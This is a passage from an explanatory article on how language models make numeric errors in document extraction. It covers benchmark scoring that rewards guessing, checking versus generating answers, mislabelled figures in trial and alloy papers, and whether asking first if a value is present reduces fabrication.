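| 4 | 1.50 | 75% | 15% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 99% | 19.8% |
| 365 | 1.99 | 99.7% | 19.9% |

For the model that knows nothing, the formula gives the error rate of random guessing. In the last column, going from two answers to 100 almost doubles the minimum error rate, but half of that increase has already happened at four answers, and going from 100 to 365 makes practically no difference. So the theorem gives no reason to expect far more errors on a question with hundreds of plausible values than on one with ten, if the model is equally good at telling right from wrong in both cases. It may well not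 be, because a random wrong number is often far from the truth and easy to reject, while the single wrong answer to a true/false question may be a close call.

### What a document changes

The theorem compares producing an answer with sorting the same answers by their probability. It does not compare two questions from a user. When a user asks "Did 18 patients drop out?", the model generates a new output, "yes" or "no", which may not agree with the probability it would have given to "18" if asked for the number.

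The theorem's restriction to base models also matters, because companies train their models further before release, partly to make them abstain. OpenAI states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. In the theorem's terms, it would have a large δ, and a well-behaved assistant should too.

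The biggest difference in extraction is that the model can read the document. If a trial report says that 240 patients were randomised, a competent model will give "240" a high probability and every other number almost none. Its err_iiv is then close to zero, and so is the bound, even though hundreds of other numbers would look plausible. This fits the results on the German doctors' letters, where the best models copied every body weight correctly.

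If the document doesn't contain the requested item, any number is an error, so the argument applies if the model can't distinguish an abstention from a plausible number. The experiments on unsolvable mathematics problems leave it uncertain whether models detect that an item is missing.

The argument can also apply when the evidence is present but the model can't use it. OpenAI's researchers asked models how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and other models gave answers as high as 7. The question contains the word, but the model receives it as tokens such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. The larger answer space allowed more kinds of wrong answers, but it did not cause the original error.

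### Scoring that rewards guessing

Further training could teach models to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to do this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, which tends to favor models that guess.

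If a model's best guess has a probability q of being right, and a wrong answer costs L points, its expected score is

q − (1 − q) × L.

Abstaining scores 0. If the model has no idea of the answer, its chance q of guessing correctly is 1/2 for a yes/no question and 1/100 for a number with 100 equally plausible values.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Guessing yes/no | Guessing the number | Abstaining |
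|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.98 | 0 |
| 3 | −1.00 | −2.96 | 0 |
| 9 | −4.00 | −8.90 | 0 |

If wrong answers aren't penalized, guessing has a higher expected reward than abstaining on both questions, which can explain why a model guesses at all. But the expected reward for guessing is 50 times larger on the yes/no question, so this kind of scoring can't explain why a model would guess numbers more readily than it guesses yes or no. When the model does guess blindly at the number, it will be wrong 99 times out of 100.

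Even a small penalty for wrong answers would discourage blind guesses at numbers. If a guess has probability q of being right, abstaining scores better on average once the penalty exceeds q/(1 − q), which is 1 for the yes/no question but only about 0.01 for the number. In practice, models' guesses aren't blind, so the penalty would have to be larger. For a model that gives its top number a 30% chance of being right, abstaining would score better only if the penalty exceeded about 0.43.

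The reasoning above holds only if abstaining never earns a point. On an extraction test where some items are absent from the document, abstaining sometimes does earn one, which is why always answering "not stated" beat blind guessing on the 100 trial reports. The incentive to guess comes from benchmarks on which every question has an answer. According to OpenAI's paper, giving models a search tool doesn't remove this incentive, because guessing still improves the expected score whenever the search finds nothing.

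Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the appeal of a simple fix, in which a model answers each question twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. They gave four models from 2025 the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. The table gives percentages of all questions, and the percentages of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

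| Model | Correct, without fix | Correct, with fix | Wrong, without fix | Wrong, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The fix removed far more wrong answers than correct ones in all four models. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would still rank each model lower for using it, but all four would score higher if the leaderboard also deducted one point for each wrong answer.

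Kalai and colleagues propose telling models the scoring rule along with the question. When they did this with a penalty of 1 for an error, the models' scores rose even without the fix, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.18. Knowing the penalty made the models more careful, but not nearly careful enough when it was 3 or 9. At those penalties, all four models scored below zero without the fix, so they would have done better by never answering.

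This experiment shows that ordinary scoring would discourage developers from adopting a useful fix. To show that scoring made the models guess in the first place, researchers would have to train the same model under different scoring rules.

### Is checking really easier?

If judging is easier than producing, a model should be able to reject many wrong answers that it would itself give. This is possible in theory. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a model can learn to score correct solutions above incorrect ones while its chance of producing a correct one grows by no more than a constant factor. If that chance was one in a million and the factor is 10, the model can recognise a correct solution but will still almost never produce one.

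Davidson and colleagues saw something similar when they trained eight small and medium-sized open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to verify each kind of fact before they could produce it, and for a while they verified well above chance while producing almost no correct answers. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while verification declined more slowly. But when the researchers replaced an answer in the training texts with a new one, the models produced the new answer and still accepted the old one as well as the new.

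Their tests of commercial models are closer to value questions, because the answers were stock index prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The false statements contained slightly altered figures, such as an index price up to 2% off. The last column corrects verification for chance as described earlier, so 0 means guessing.

| Model | Produced the right answer | Judged statements correctly | Judging, corrected for chance |
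|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 0.34 |
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 73% | 0.46 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30% | 63% | 0.26 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0% | 39% | −0.22 |

Every model looks 18 to 39 points better at judging, but no more than 2 points better after the correction. The basketball games from around 2013, where GPT 5.4 kept an 18-point advantage, are therefore not typical of the whole test. The lottery draws probably pull the average down. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same altered draw in 40% of cases.

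GPT 5.4 accepted 82% of the true statements but rejected only 64% of the false ones. More reasoning widened this gap to 90% and 61% but did not change the model's ability to produce the answers. A model with this bias leans toward approving any number it is given.

Davidson and colleagues also mention that Yuda Song and others found no gap for one model on factual questions, and that West and others found models producing good outputs that they could not judge well. They suspect that the model in the first study knew the facts thoroughly, since the gap closes once a model has seen a fact often enough. That is plausible, but it means that checking is easier only for moderately familiar facts.

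The evidence is just as mixed when models check their own answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) asked models whether their answers contained hallucinations. On short trivia answers, the models scored between 0.81 and 0.89, where 0.5 is chance, and the larger Llama model did clearly better than the smaller one. Performance dropped sharply on long texts with many facts.

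In *The Riddle of Reflection* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 39% of the Indian riddles, the best result of any model in the study. When asked to judge its own answers, it approved all the correct ones but rejected only 4.34% of the wrong ones. Keeping only the approved answers would have raised the share of correct ones from 39% to about 40%.

Other experiments suggest that a model's apparent bias towards its own work is at most part of the problem. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at catching errors in its own solutions. But GPT-5 also caught the fewest errors in Gemini's solutions, so these errors may have been hard to spot. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether answers to multiple-choice questions were right. Neither model gained an advantage from judging its own answers. Qwen judged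 both models' answers better than Llama did, apparently because it knew more of the correct answers.

A model's judgment of an answer can depend more on whether it is given the reasoning than on who wrote the answer. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compared judges given only an answer with judges also given the reasoning behind it. The reasoning misled the judges, and a model judging an answer it had just written behaved much like one judging somebody else's. This suggests that a model should check a number without being given the reasoning that led to it.

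Training a model to check answers seems to make it better at producing them too. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) rewarded models only for correctly judging candidate solutions, yet they became about as accurate at solving the problems as models trained to solve them. The two skills evidently overlap, at least for reasoning problems, where checking a solution often means redoing some of the work. Checking a dropout figure against a trial report mostly means finding the right sentence, and none of these experiments tested that kind of checking.

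## What goes wrong when the number is in the document?

When a model gets a number wrong even though the document contains it, it usually gives another number from the same document, such as the figure for a different group or date. Some extraction pipelines begin with a gate, a yes/no check on whether the document gives a value, and pass on only the items judged present. A gate is meant to prevent fabrications, but it can't prevent misextractions, because the value is in the document and "yes" is the correct answer.

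### Right number, wrong label

A number in a trial report means little without a description of what it measures. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies each result by its comparison, population, outcome, time point and analysis conditions. A model can copy the number correctly and still get any of these wrong.

Suppose the invented trial report also said that pressure in the drug group had fallen by 8 mmHg after 6 weeks. The correct answer to the question "By how much had systolic pressure fallen in the drug group after 12 weeks?" is 11 mmHg. The table shows some wrong answers.

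| Error | Answer | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong group | 4 mmHg | The placebo group's figure |
| Wrong time point | 8 mmHg | The figure for week 6 |
| Wrong unit | 11 kPa | The right digits, but 11 kPa is about 83 mmHg |
| Rounding | 10 mmHg | 11 rounded to the nearest ten |
| Unrequested calculation | 7 mmHg | The difference between the groups, 11 − 4 |

Tables with many similar rows make it easy to pick the wrong group. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop*, had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract results from a lung cancer trial that reported survival separately for several types of tumour. For one type, the model swapped the two treatment groups' median survival times, 10.2 and 8.4 months, so the treatment with longer survival appeared to have shorter survival. It made the same mistake for another type, and only 55.6%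 of its survival entries were correct. This is only one trial, and Ren and colleagues used it to show why their own system was needed.

Times and dates get mixed up in a similar way. *Agentic Literature Extraction Augments Targeted Protein Degradation Databases* (2026) describes a model that attached a time of 6–9 hours from one experiment to a separate measurement made at 12 hours. In *Dementia-R1* (2026), experts checked 600 scores that a model had extracted from clinical notes and found 11 errors. The model had assigned some scores to the wrong visit and had misunderstood an abbreviation in four cases, for example reading "GDS" as the Geriatric Depression Scale when it meant the Global Deterioration Scale.

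Wrong units seem to be less common. Companies often print their accounts in thousands of dollars, so a table entry of 750,000 means $750 million. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* (Cao, Raman and colleagues, 2024) found that models from 2023 could convert such entries correctly. In the trial reports that Li and colleagues studied, wrong units and vague answers together made up only about 2% of the errors.

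Rounding is often harmless. The protein study lists a mismatch between 25.12 and 25.1 nanomolar, which arose when someone converted the value from a logarithm, but doesn't count it as a real error. Calculation errors can be more serious. One summary in Cao and colleagues' study gave a company's unsecured loans as 600 million dollars, although the report listed loans of 300 million and 250 million, which add up to 550 million.

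Cao and colleagues checked the numbers in summaries of 20 financial reports for each of three models. Between 4% and 6.5% of the numbers were wrong, depending on the model. The most common error was using a number from the report in the wrong context, which affected 1.6–3.3% of all numbers. At most 0.8% were fabricated. The rate of context errors may be slightly too high, because the published example of one appears to be correct. The summary gives subscriptions as 89% of revenue in 2018, and the report gives the same figure for both 2017 and 2018.

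### Forty errors from alloy papers

Wang, Raj and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed breakdown of such errors in *Reliable End-to-End Material Information Extraction from the Literature*. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract data from 100 articles about alloys, which described 396 materials. For each material, the model had to find 47 features, including composition, heat treatment, internal structure and mechanical properties. The researchers then classified the 40 errors their best pipeline made on mechanical properties.

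In 25 of the 40, the model confused one material or condition with another. In one article, hardness rose from 330 in the "solutionized condition" to 380 after 50 hours of ageing, a heat treatment. The model misinterpreted "solutionized", which meant the state before ageing, and assigned the 330 to a partly aged sample. Another article mentioned "a high yield strength approaching 1.0 GPa" in a passage about how far the alloy could stretch. The model recorded the yield strength as exactly 1.0 GPa, although the actual figure appeared elsewhere.

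Some of the confusion came from gaps in the articles. When an article described one sample fully and another only partly, the model sometimes gave the second sample the first one's figures. Strictly speaking, this is fabrication, because the second sample's value was absent. A gate might catch it, but only if its question is about that particular sample. A more general question, such as whether the article reported hardness at all, would get a "yes".

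Five errors came from calculations that the model should not have made. One article gave the strength of an alloy's base material as 165 MPa and the contribution of small particles within it as 244.3 MPa. The model added them and recorded a strength of 409 MPa, which nobody had measured. Simple addition is one theory of how the two effects combine, but the database was supposed to contain only measurements.

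The other ten errors were omissions, mostly where the article gave a value indirectly. For example, to get a strength described as "1200 MPa higher than the ST condition", a reader has to find the strength in the ST condition and add 1,200. The model failed to make calculations like this, as well as making some it shouldn't have. An instruction never to calculate might have prevented the 409, but it wouldn't have prevented the omissions. Wang and colleagues blame a lack of knowledge about when a calculation makes physical sense.

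### Does keeping the source text help?

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of organising the extraction. The single-pass pipeline extracted everything at once. The multi-stage pipeline first listed the materials with their composition and processing, then extracted the structure and properties of each one, and then checked all the results against the article. The third pipeline used the same stages but also had the model record the passage behind each value and gave these passages to later stages.

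They scored the pipelines by precision and recall, and by the F1 score, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose an article gives ten values and a model returns eight, six of them correct. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, its recall is 6/10 = 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. F1 is closer to the lower of the two scores, so a model can't get a high F1 by returning only a few safe values or by returning every number in the article.

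| | Single-pass | Multi-stage | Multi-stage with source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials missed, out of 396 | 37 | 43 | 13 |
| F1, all features | 0.869 | 0.886 | 0.959 |
| Precision, internal structure | 0.880 | 0.854 | 0.934 |
| Recall, internal structure | 0.828 | 0.927 | 0.968 |
| Precision, mechanical properties | 0.978 | 0.970 | 0.941 |
| Recall, mechanical properties | 0.896 | 0.944 | 0.991 |

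(The rows for structure and properties cover only the materials that each pipeline found. The paper's text swaps two of the precision figures for properties, and the table here follows its results table.)

Keeping the source text clearly helped overall. Splitting the work into stages did little by itself, and the pipeline without source text missed more materials than the single-pass one. One reason was that later stages lacked the context needed to interpret labels. An article might compare "the FSA specimen" with "the FSP condition", and without the surrounding text the model could not identify these materials. The single-pass pipeline also listed 12 materials that the researchers had not made, such as those from other people's work discussed in the article.

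For mechanical properties, however, the pipeline with source text had the lowest precision. About 6% of the values it extracted were wrong, compared with 2% for the single-pass pipeline. Precision rose slightly for the three tensile properties, which include yield strength. Most of the decline came from measurements made above or below room temperature, which the single-pass pipeline had often left blank. The pipeline with source text probably extracted more of the difficult values and got some wrong.

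The recall of 0.991 means only that the pipeline left very few properties blank. Some of the values it filled in were wrong, but Wang and colleagues count a wrong value against precision and lower recall only when the model leaves a field empty. Similarly, the "zero false positives" in their abstract refers to invented materials rather than wrong values.

### Finding numbers and attaching them

Newer models are good at finding numbers. *LitXBench* (Chong and Colindres, 2026) tested models on 19 alloy papers containing 1,426 measurements. When asked for every value of a single property in a paper, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an F1 of 0.95 for hardness, 0.91 for each of two measures of strength, and 0.90 and 0.88 for two measures of how far a material deforms before it breaks. For four of these five properties, recall was higher than precision, so the model was more likely to include a number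 that didn't belong than to miss one that did.

These scores are strong evidence that models can extract numbers, but the task left out the hardest part, which is matching each number to what it describes. The prompt specified the unit and asked for a list of numbers without labels. If a paper gives a hardness of 330 for one alloy and 380 for another, "330, 380" is correct even if the model can't tell which value belongs to which alloy. The task therefore could not detect the most common error in Wang and colleagues' study.

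When Gemini had to extract whole experiments, its F1 for measurements was only 0.71. That task also covered many more properties, so the difficulty of matching numbers to materials may not explain the whole drop. In another test, Chong and Colindres gave models the paper and a scrambled list of the correct measurements and processing conditions, and asked them to group the list by material. Gemini's overall F1 was 0.92, compared with 0.77 when it had to find everything itself. The smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5 reached only 0.75 even when given the correct values. So Gemini, the strongest model, could match most numbers to their materials when it was given the relevant numbers.

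*Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis* (Tan and D'Souza, 2026) found much worse results. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-VL were given 52 papers from five fields and asked for increasingly complete records. The average F1 fell from 0.70 for a study's sample size to 0.26 for pairs of variables, such as compassion and burnout, and to 0.21 when the models also had to name the statistical method. It was 0.00 when the record also had to include the conditions and the effect size, such as a correlation.

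Tan and D'Souza attribute the failures to models not keeping related items together. Of 2,403 wrong records, 518 (22%) joined a real pair of variables to the method, effect size or conditions of a different analysis in the same paper. This happened most often when a paper used the same variables in several tables. In a larger set of 4,430 wrong records, 688 (16%) swapped the predictor and the outcome.

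These counts only partly support the explanation. More than three quarters of the 2,403 wrong records had some other problem, and one of the two tasks they came from didn't ask for an effect size, so some of the 518 contained no misplaced number. The score of 0.00 is also a doubtful measure of numeric ability. Every field had to match, so a correct correlation got no credit if the model named a variable differently from the annotator. Tan and D'Souza's own error analysis gives an average recall of 0.32 to 0.45 for the same task, depending on how many results a paper contained, which is hard to reconcile with an F1 of zero.

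Documents with fewer competing numbers seem to be easier. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b filled in forms from ultrasound reports on endometriosis. An ultrasound report normally describes one patient on one day, so there are few other numbers to confuse with the right one. The model got 92.7% of numeric fields right and did worse on text and fixed-category fields. Most of its numeric errors were omissions or formatting problems, such as failing to split the dimensions of a growth into separate fields. The human who did the same job made that mistake too.

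### Near misses on medical thresholds

A model can also give a number that is close to the right one but isn't the value of anything else in the document. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, an expert confirmed 59 hallucinations, and 25 of them were wrong numeric thresholds, such as a shifted cut-off or dose.

GPT-5.4 wrote these answers from memory, without seeing the guidelines, so it didn't make the 25 errors by misreading them. The errors also don't show that numbers are riskier than other content, because half of the questions came from a guideline chosen partly for its many thresholds, and the prompt told the model to be specific about thresholds. Calculating an error rate would also require a count of the thresholds the model got right.

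The next step in the study is closer to extraction. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, received each claim with five passages retrieved from the guidelines and judged whether the passages supported it. It rejected claims 606 times, counting repeats across runs and search settings, but only 284 of these rejections concerned real hallucinations. In 235 cases the claim agreed with the guideline. The pipeline rewrote every rejected claim, including the ones that agreed with the guideline, and the rewriting introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors still flagged in the final answers.

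The checker also accepted some claims that were close but wrong. The expert reviewed 100 accepted claims and found five that were wrong, though none was an outright invention. Two gave a threshold of 175 heartbeats per minute where the guideline gives 170. The checker didn't necessarily misread the number, because the search may have failed to retrieve the right passage in some of these cases.

### Are the digits to blame?

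Models receive long numbers in pieces, either as groups of up to three digits or as single digits, depending on the model. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) links uneven groups to errors in long additions, but this may not apply to copying a number from a document.

Language models rarely seem to make errors when copying short numbers. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) counted copying errors in nine models' solutions to word problems, which had six levels of increasingly large numbers. It found none at the fourth level, in 100 solutions per model, and 7 in 900 solutions at the highest level. The small model Qwen 2.5 7B made four of those seven errors. GPT-4o made none at any of the three levels checked.

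Models have more trouble copying long numbers. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi-K2.6 transcribed pages given as text or images. All three copied one set of pages perfectly in both forms. On other pages, many of the discrepancies involved long runs of digits, where the models repeated a stretch, miscounted zeros or swapped digits. Some of these errors occurred only with images, so the models may have had trouble seeing the digits.

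*Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) covers a more demanding case, in which models copy long lists of numbers into a program. It cites evidence that some models represent numbers digit by digit, which would explain why a miscopied number tends to have a wrong digit somewhere instead of being slightly too high or too low.

Most figures that people extract from reports have only a few digits. All 40 errors in Wang and colleagues' study fall into three categories, none of which is a copying error. Swapping 10.2 and 8.4 months isn't a copying error either. The way models split digits is therefore probably a minor cause of errors in ordinary figures, though it could matter for account numbers or long columns of data.

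### Why yes/no questions hide these errors

A model can misread a number and still answer a yes/no question correctly. Suppose a report says that blood pressure fell by 11 mmHg in the drug group and 4 mmHg in the placebo group, and the model attributes the 4 to the drug group. If asked how far pressure fell in the drug group, it will answer incorrectly. But "yes" is still the right answer to "Does the report state how far pressure fell in the drug group?" and to "Did pressure in the drug group fall by more than 2 mmHg?"

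For a verification question with a threshold, the misreading matters only if the threshold lies between the two numbers. Let v be the correct value, w the value the model has in mind, and R the width of a range that contains both. If the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, then

probability of a wrong answer = |v − w| / R.

With v = 11, w = 4 and thresholds between 0 and 20, the probability of a wrong yes/no answer is 7/20, or 35%. The same misreading always makes the answer to the value question wrong. For a near miss, such as reading 170 as 175 with thresholds between 100 and 200, the probability of a wrong yes/no answer is only 5%.

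Part of the gap between numeric and yes/no questions may therefore come from misreadings that affect both but show up mainly in the numeric answers. These misreadings don't matter for some purposes, such as Chong and Colindres's example of searching for papers that report a material with a hardness above 450. Confusing 330 with 380 would put a wrong value in a database, but it wouldn't change the result of that search. Someone who needs the actual figure gains much less from yes/no questions, because narrowing it down would probably require a question that separates 4 from 11.

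The protection also disappears when the question contains an exact figure. To answer "Did pressure in the drug group fall by 4 mmHg?" correctly, a model has to identify the 4 as the placebo group's figure. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025) tested something similar by planting errors in data that people had extracted from ten sources and asking a model to check the entries. Swapping two columns and swapping rows put the wrong information in 40 cells. The model reported all 40 as correct and cited page numbers for them.

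## Does asking first whether the value is there reduce fabrication?

Asking a model whether a document contains a value before asking for the value probably reduces fabrication, but it also makes the model omit more values that are there. The evidence is limited, because only two published studies seem to have run the same models with and without this extra step, and they reached opposite results. In the study where the step helped, giving the model examples helped much more.

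### How a gate works

A gate is a presence question that decides whether the software asks for a value at all. For each document and each field, the software

1. asks the model whether the document gives the information
2. records "unknown" and moves on if the model answers "no"
3. asks for the value if the model answers "yes"

For the invented trial report used earlier, the software prompts the model with "Does the report state how many patients dropped out?" The model outputs "no", and the software records "unknown" without requesting a number. For the number randomised, the model outputs "yes", and the software requests the figure only after that.

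There are good reasons to expect that asking first will reduce fabrication. Asking whether the report gives a figure doesn't presuppose that it does. And if the answer is no, the model doesn't have to fill in a number field that doesn't accept null, though making the field nullable would also solve that problem. But the same model usually answers both questions, so if it fails to detect that a figure is missing when asked for the figure, it may also fail when asked whether the figure is there.

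### Filtering sentences

Polak and Morgan (2023) describe an early version of this idea in *Extracting Accurate Materials Data from Research Papers with Conversational Language Models*. Their method, ChatExtract, collects measurements from materials science papers by showing the model one sentence at a time and asking whether the sentence gives a value for the property of interest. Even in papers found by keyword search, only about one sentence in 100 does. If the model answers yes, ChatExtract shows it the sentence again with the preceding sentence and the paper's title, and the model extracts the material, value and unit. If there are several values, ChatExtract then asks yes/no follow-up questions about each extracted entry, worded to suggest that the entry may be wrong.

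Polak and Morgan tested this on the bulk modulus, a measure of how strongly a material resists compression. They collected 100 sentences containing 179 values, along with 9,164 irrelevant sentences. A simple program discarded the irrelevant sentences that had no digits, which left 1,912 for the models. With follow-up questions, GPT-4 reached 90.8% precision and 87.7% recall. Without them, recall rose to 98.9% but precision fell to 42.7%. This means the follow-ups cut the number of false values from roughly 240 to 16, and the number of correct values from roughly 177 to 157.

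Both versions started with the sentence filter, so the filter failed to prevent the 240 false values. Almost all of them came from sentences that gave no bulk modulus, since precision on the sentences that did was above 99%. Many were presumably other figures from the same sentence, such as a different elastic property in the same unit. The follow-up verification questions, asked after extraction, removed most of the false values. Polak and Morgan didn't test a version without the filter, so we don't know how many fabrications it prevented.

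*Dynamic In-context Learning with Conversational Models for Data Extraction* (Ekuma, 2024) introduces PropertyExtractor, which also screens text for relevance before extracting data, and adds recent successful extractions to the prompt as examples. Ekuma found relevant data in about 13% of sentences. When extracting the thickness of very thin materials, its precision was about 96% and its recall 94%, but these figures are for the whole system and don't show what the screening contributed.

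Judging a single sentence is also easier than judging a whole document. A model can check a few words to determine that a sentence contains no dropout figure, but it would have to check every page and table to determine the same about a trial report.

### A gate on an emergency department form

*sebis at CRF Filling 2026* (Sommer, Till and Matthes, 2026) has the clearest comparison of extraction with and without first asking whether the value is there. It describes an entry in a competition to fill in a research form from the notes of an Italian emergency department. The form has 134 items about patients with breathing difficulties, and most notes give only a few of them.

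Kaczmarek, Ferrazzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Automatic Filling of Case Report Forms* that the correct entry was "unknown" for 96.4% of items in the 290 notes of the original Italian release of the data. They asked the small model Llama-3 8B about each item separately, without first asking whether the value was there, but allowed "unknown" as an answer. It gave a value for only about 6% of the absent items, but there were so many of these that the fabricated values outnumbered the correct ones by almost four to one. When most items are absent, even a model that rarely fabricates can produce a dataset in which most of the values are fabricated.

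Accuracy is a poor measure here, because a program that always answered "unknown" would be right 96.4% of the time. The competition used macro-F1 instead. For an item with k possible values, including "unknown", the scorer calculates F1 separately for each value and takes the average:

macro-F1 = (F1 for value 1 + … + F1 for value k) / k.

Suppose an item can be "yes", "no" or "unknown", and "unknown" is correct in 96 of 100 notes. A program that always answers "unknown" has a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 1 for "unknown", so its F1 for that answer is 0.98. Its F1 for "yes" and "no" is 0, so the average of the three, called macro-F1, is 0.33. On the real Italian data, Kaczmarek and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.353 for this strategy.

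Sommer and colleagues used MedGemma-27B, an open model trained on medical text, and ran it on their own hardware so patient data could stay under the hospital's control. For each item, the model first answered "y" or "n" to indicate whether the note contained information about it. After an "n", the software recorded "unknown". After a "y", a second prompt asked the model to choose from the item's permitted values or, for measurements, to copy the exact value and unit. The model could still answer "unknown" at this point.

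Either prompt could include ten examples, each a complete note with the correct answer for the item in question. Sommer and colleagues tested the gate and the examples separately and together. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

| Version | Macro-F1 | True positives | False positives | False negatives | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.330 | 7.35% | 92.35% | 0.30% | 7% | 96% |
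| Gate only | 0.423 | 26.15% | 66.00% | 7.85% | 28% | 77% |
| Examples only | 0.572 | 40.00% | 50.46% | 9.54% | 44% | 81% |
| Gate and examples | 0.604 | 40.56% | 44.66% | 14.79% | 48% | 73% |

The gate raised macro-F1 by 0.093 without examples and by 0.032, about a third as much, with them, although Sommer and colleagues call the effects of the gate and the examples additive.

The paper labels the three middle columns as rates, but they add up to 100% in every row. An ordinary true-positive rate and false-negative rate are both shares of the present items, so those two alone would add up to 100%. These figures must instead be shares of all outcomes other than a correct "unknown", so the 44.66% in the last row doesn't mean that the model made up values for 44.66% of the absent items.

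This probably explains a mistake in the paper's discussion, which says the version with neither gate nor examples was overly conservative and missed most positive cases. In fact, the model was filling in far too much, since false positives made up 92.35% of the outcomes and false negatives only 0.30%. The paper's description would be correct if 7.35% were the true-positive rate.

When the model has no examples, the gate clearly reduces false values relative to correct ones. For every 100 correct values, it cut false ones from about 1,256 to 252, while omissions rose from 4 to 30. With examples, the change was much smaller. False values fell from 126 to 110 per 100 correct ones, and omissions rose from 24 to 36. An ordinary F1 calculated from the same shares rose only from 0.571 to 0.577. When the model has examples, then, the gate mostly replaces false values with omissions, and whether that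 is worthwhile depends on how much more harm a false value does than an omission.

### Did the model see the answers?

The competition supplied only ten training notes, and Sommer and colleagues used all ten as examples for every item. They report running the comparison on a development set derived from the training data. If the notes in that set were among the ten examples, the prompt would have contained the right answers, and the two versions with examples would look better than they were.

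The model probably didn't have the answers in its prompt, because it should then have scored close to 1, and the best version scored 0.604. The results also seem to come from more than ten notes. If the percentages in the last row come from simple counts, the smallest counts that fit are 277 true positives, 305 false positives and 101 false negatives, which implies at least 378 present items. The ten training notes have fewer than 80, judging by the results of another entry, Zabolotnii's *LLM StructCore* (2026). The competition's separate set of 80 development notes has about 370, so Sommer and colleagues may have used that set. The version with both gate and examples scored lower on the hidden test notes, at 0.55, which could be because the prompts were tuned on the development notes.

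A more serious limitation for numeric questions is that most of the form isn't numeric. Zabolotnii counts 61 yes/no items and 25 laboratory items that can take a number, and the form puts even blood pressure into categories such as "hypotensive". Sommer and colleagues don't report results by type of item. They also tested only one model, so the difference of 0.032 could easily be larger, smaller or absent in another model.

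### When the gate itself is wrong

Asking first whether a value is there can only help if the model is fairly good at telling whether information is present. In *Evaluating generative AI for qualitative data extraction in community-based fisheries management literature* (Spillias, Ollerhead and colleagues, 2025), models were bad at this. For each of 33 papers on fisheries run by local communities in the Pacific, the researchers asked 11 questions, such as how the community makes decisions. Human reviewers found an answer in 74% of the 363 combinations of paper and question.

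GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reviewers about whether there was an answer in 63% of cases. Assuming that there always was one would have given 74%. The published error rates, 15% false positives and 21% false negatives, look low because they are shares of all 363 cases. Only 26% of the cases had no answer, so the model responded to 58% (15/26) of the questions that the reviewers considered unanswerable. It responded to 72% of the answerable ones, so a response was weak evidence that an answer existed. Combining three runs raised these figures to 73% and 80%. Elicit, a commercial tool for extracting information from papers, answered all but one of the 363.

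Spillias and colleagues report almost no hallucinations, because nearly all the passages that the models quoted as evidence were in the papers. But a passage can be in a paper without answering the question. When asked how a community in the Solomon Islands monitored its fishery, Elicit listed interviews, aerial photographs and satellite images, which look like the researchers' own methods. The human reviewer had found no answer. Requiring a supporting quotation from the model probably wouldn't have prevented this answer.

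The study is only indirect evidence about asking first whether a value is there, because Spillias and colleagues didn't ask that as a separate question. They counted an answer as "present" and "no data" as "absent". The models also date from January 2024, and some of the questions were harder than looking for a number. It is harder to tell whether a paper describes how a community makes decisions than whether it gives a sample size. The human reviewers were sometimes wrong too. When Spillias and colleagues rechecked 56 model responses that had looked doubtful or very different from the human ones, they judged 28 appropriate, often with more detail than the human answer, 21 true but too general, and 7 clear misinterpretations.

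Later work suggests that the form of the presence question matters. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested whether models could spot facts missing from AI-written summaries of medical consultations. They did poorly when judging a whole summary, and better when the software first listed the facts from the consultation and then prompted them to mark each one present or absent. At an acceptable rate of false alarms, even the best method caught only a little over a third of the summaries with an omission. A gate already uses the better form because it checks for one named item at a time, but "no" may still be harder for a model to get right than "yes".

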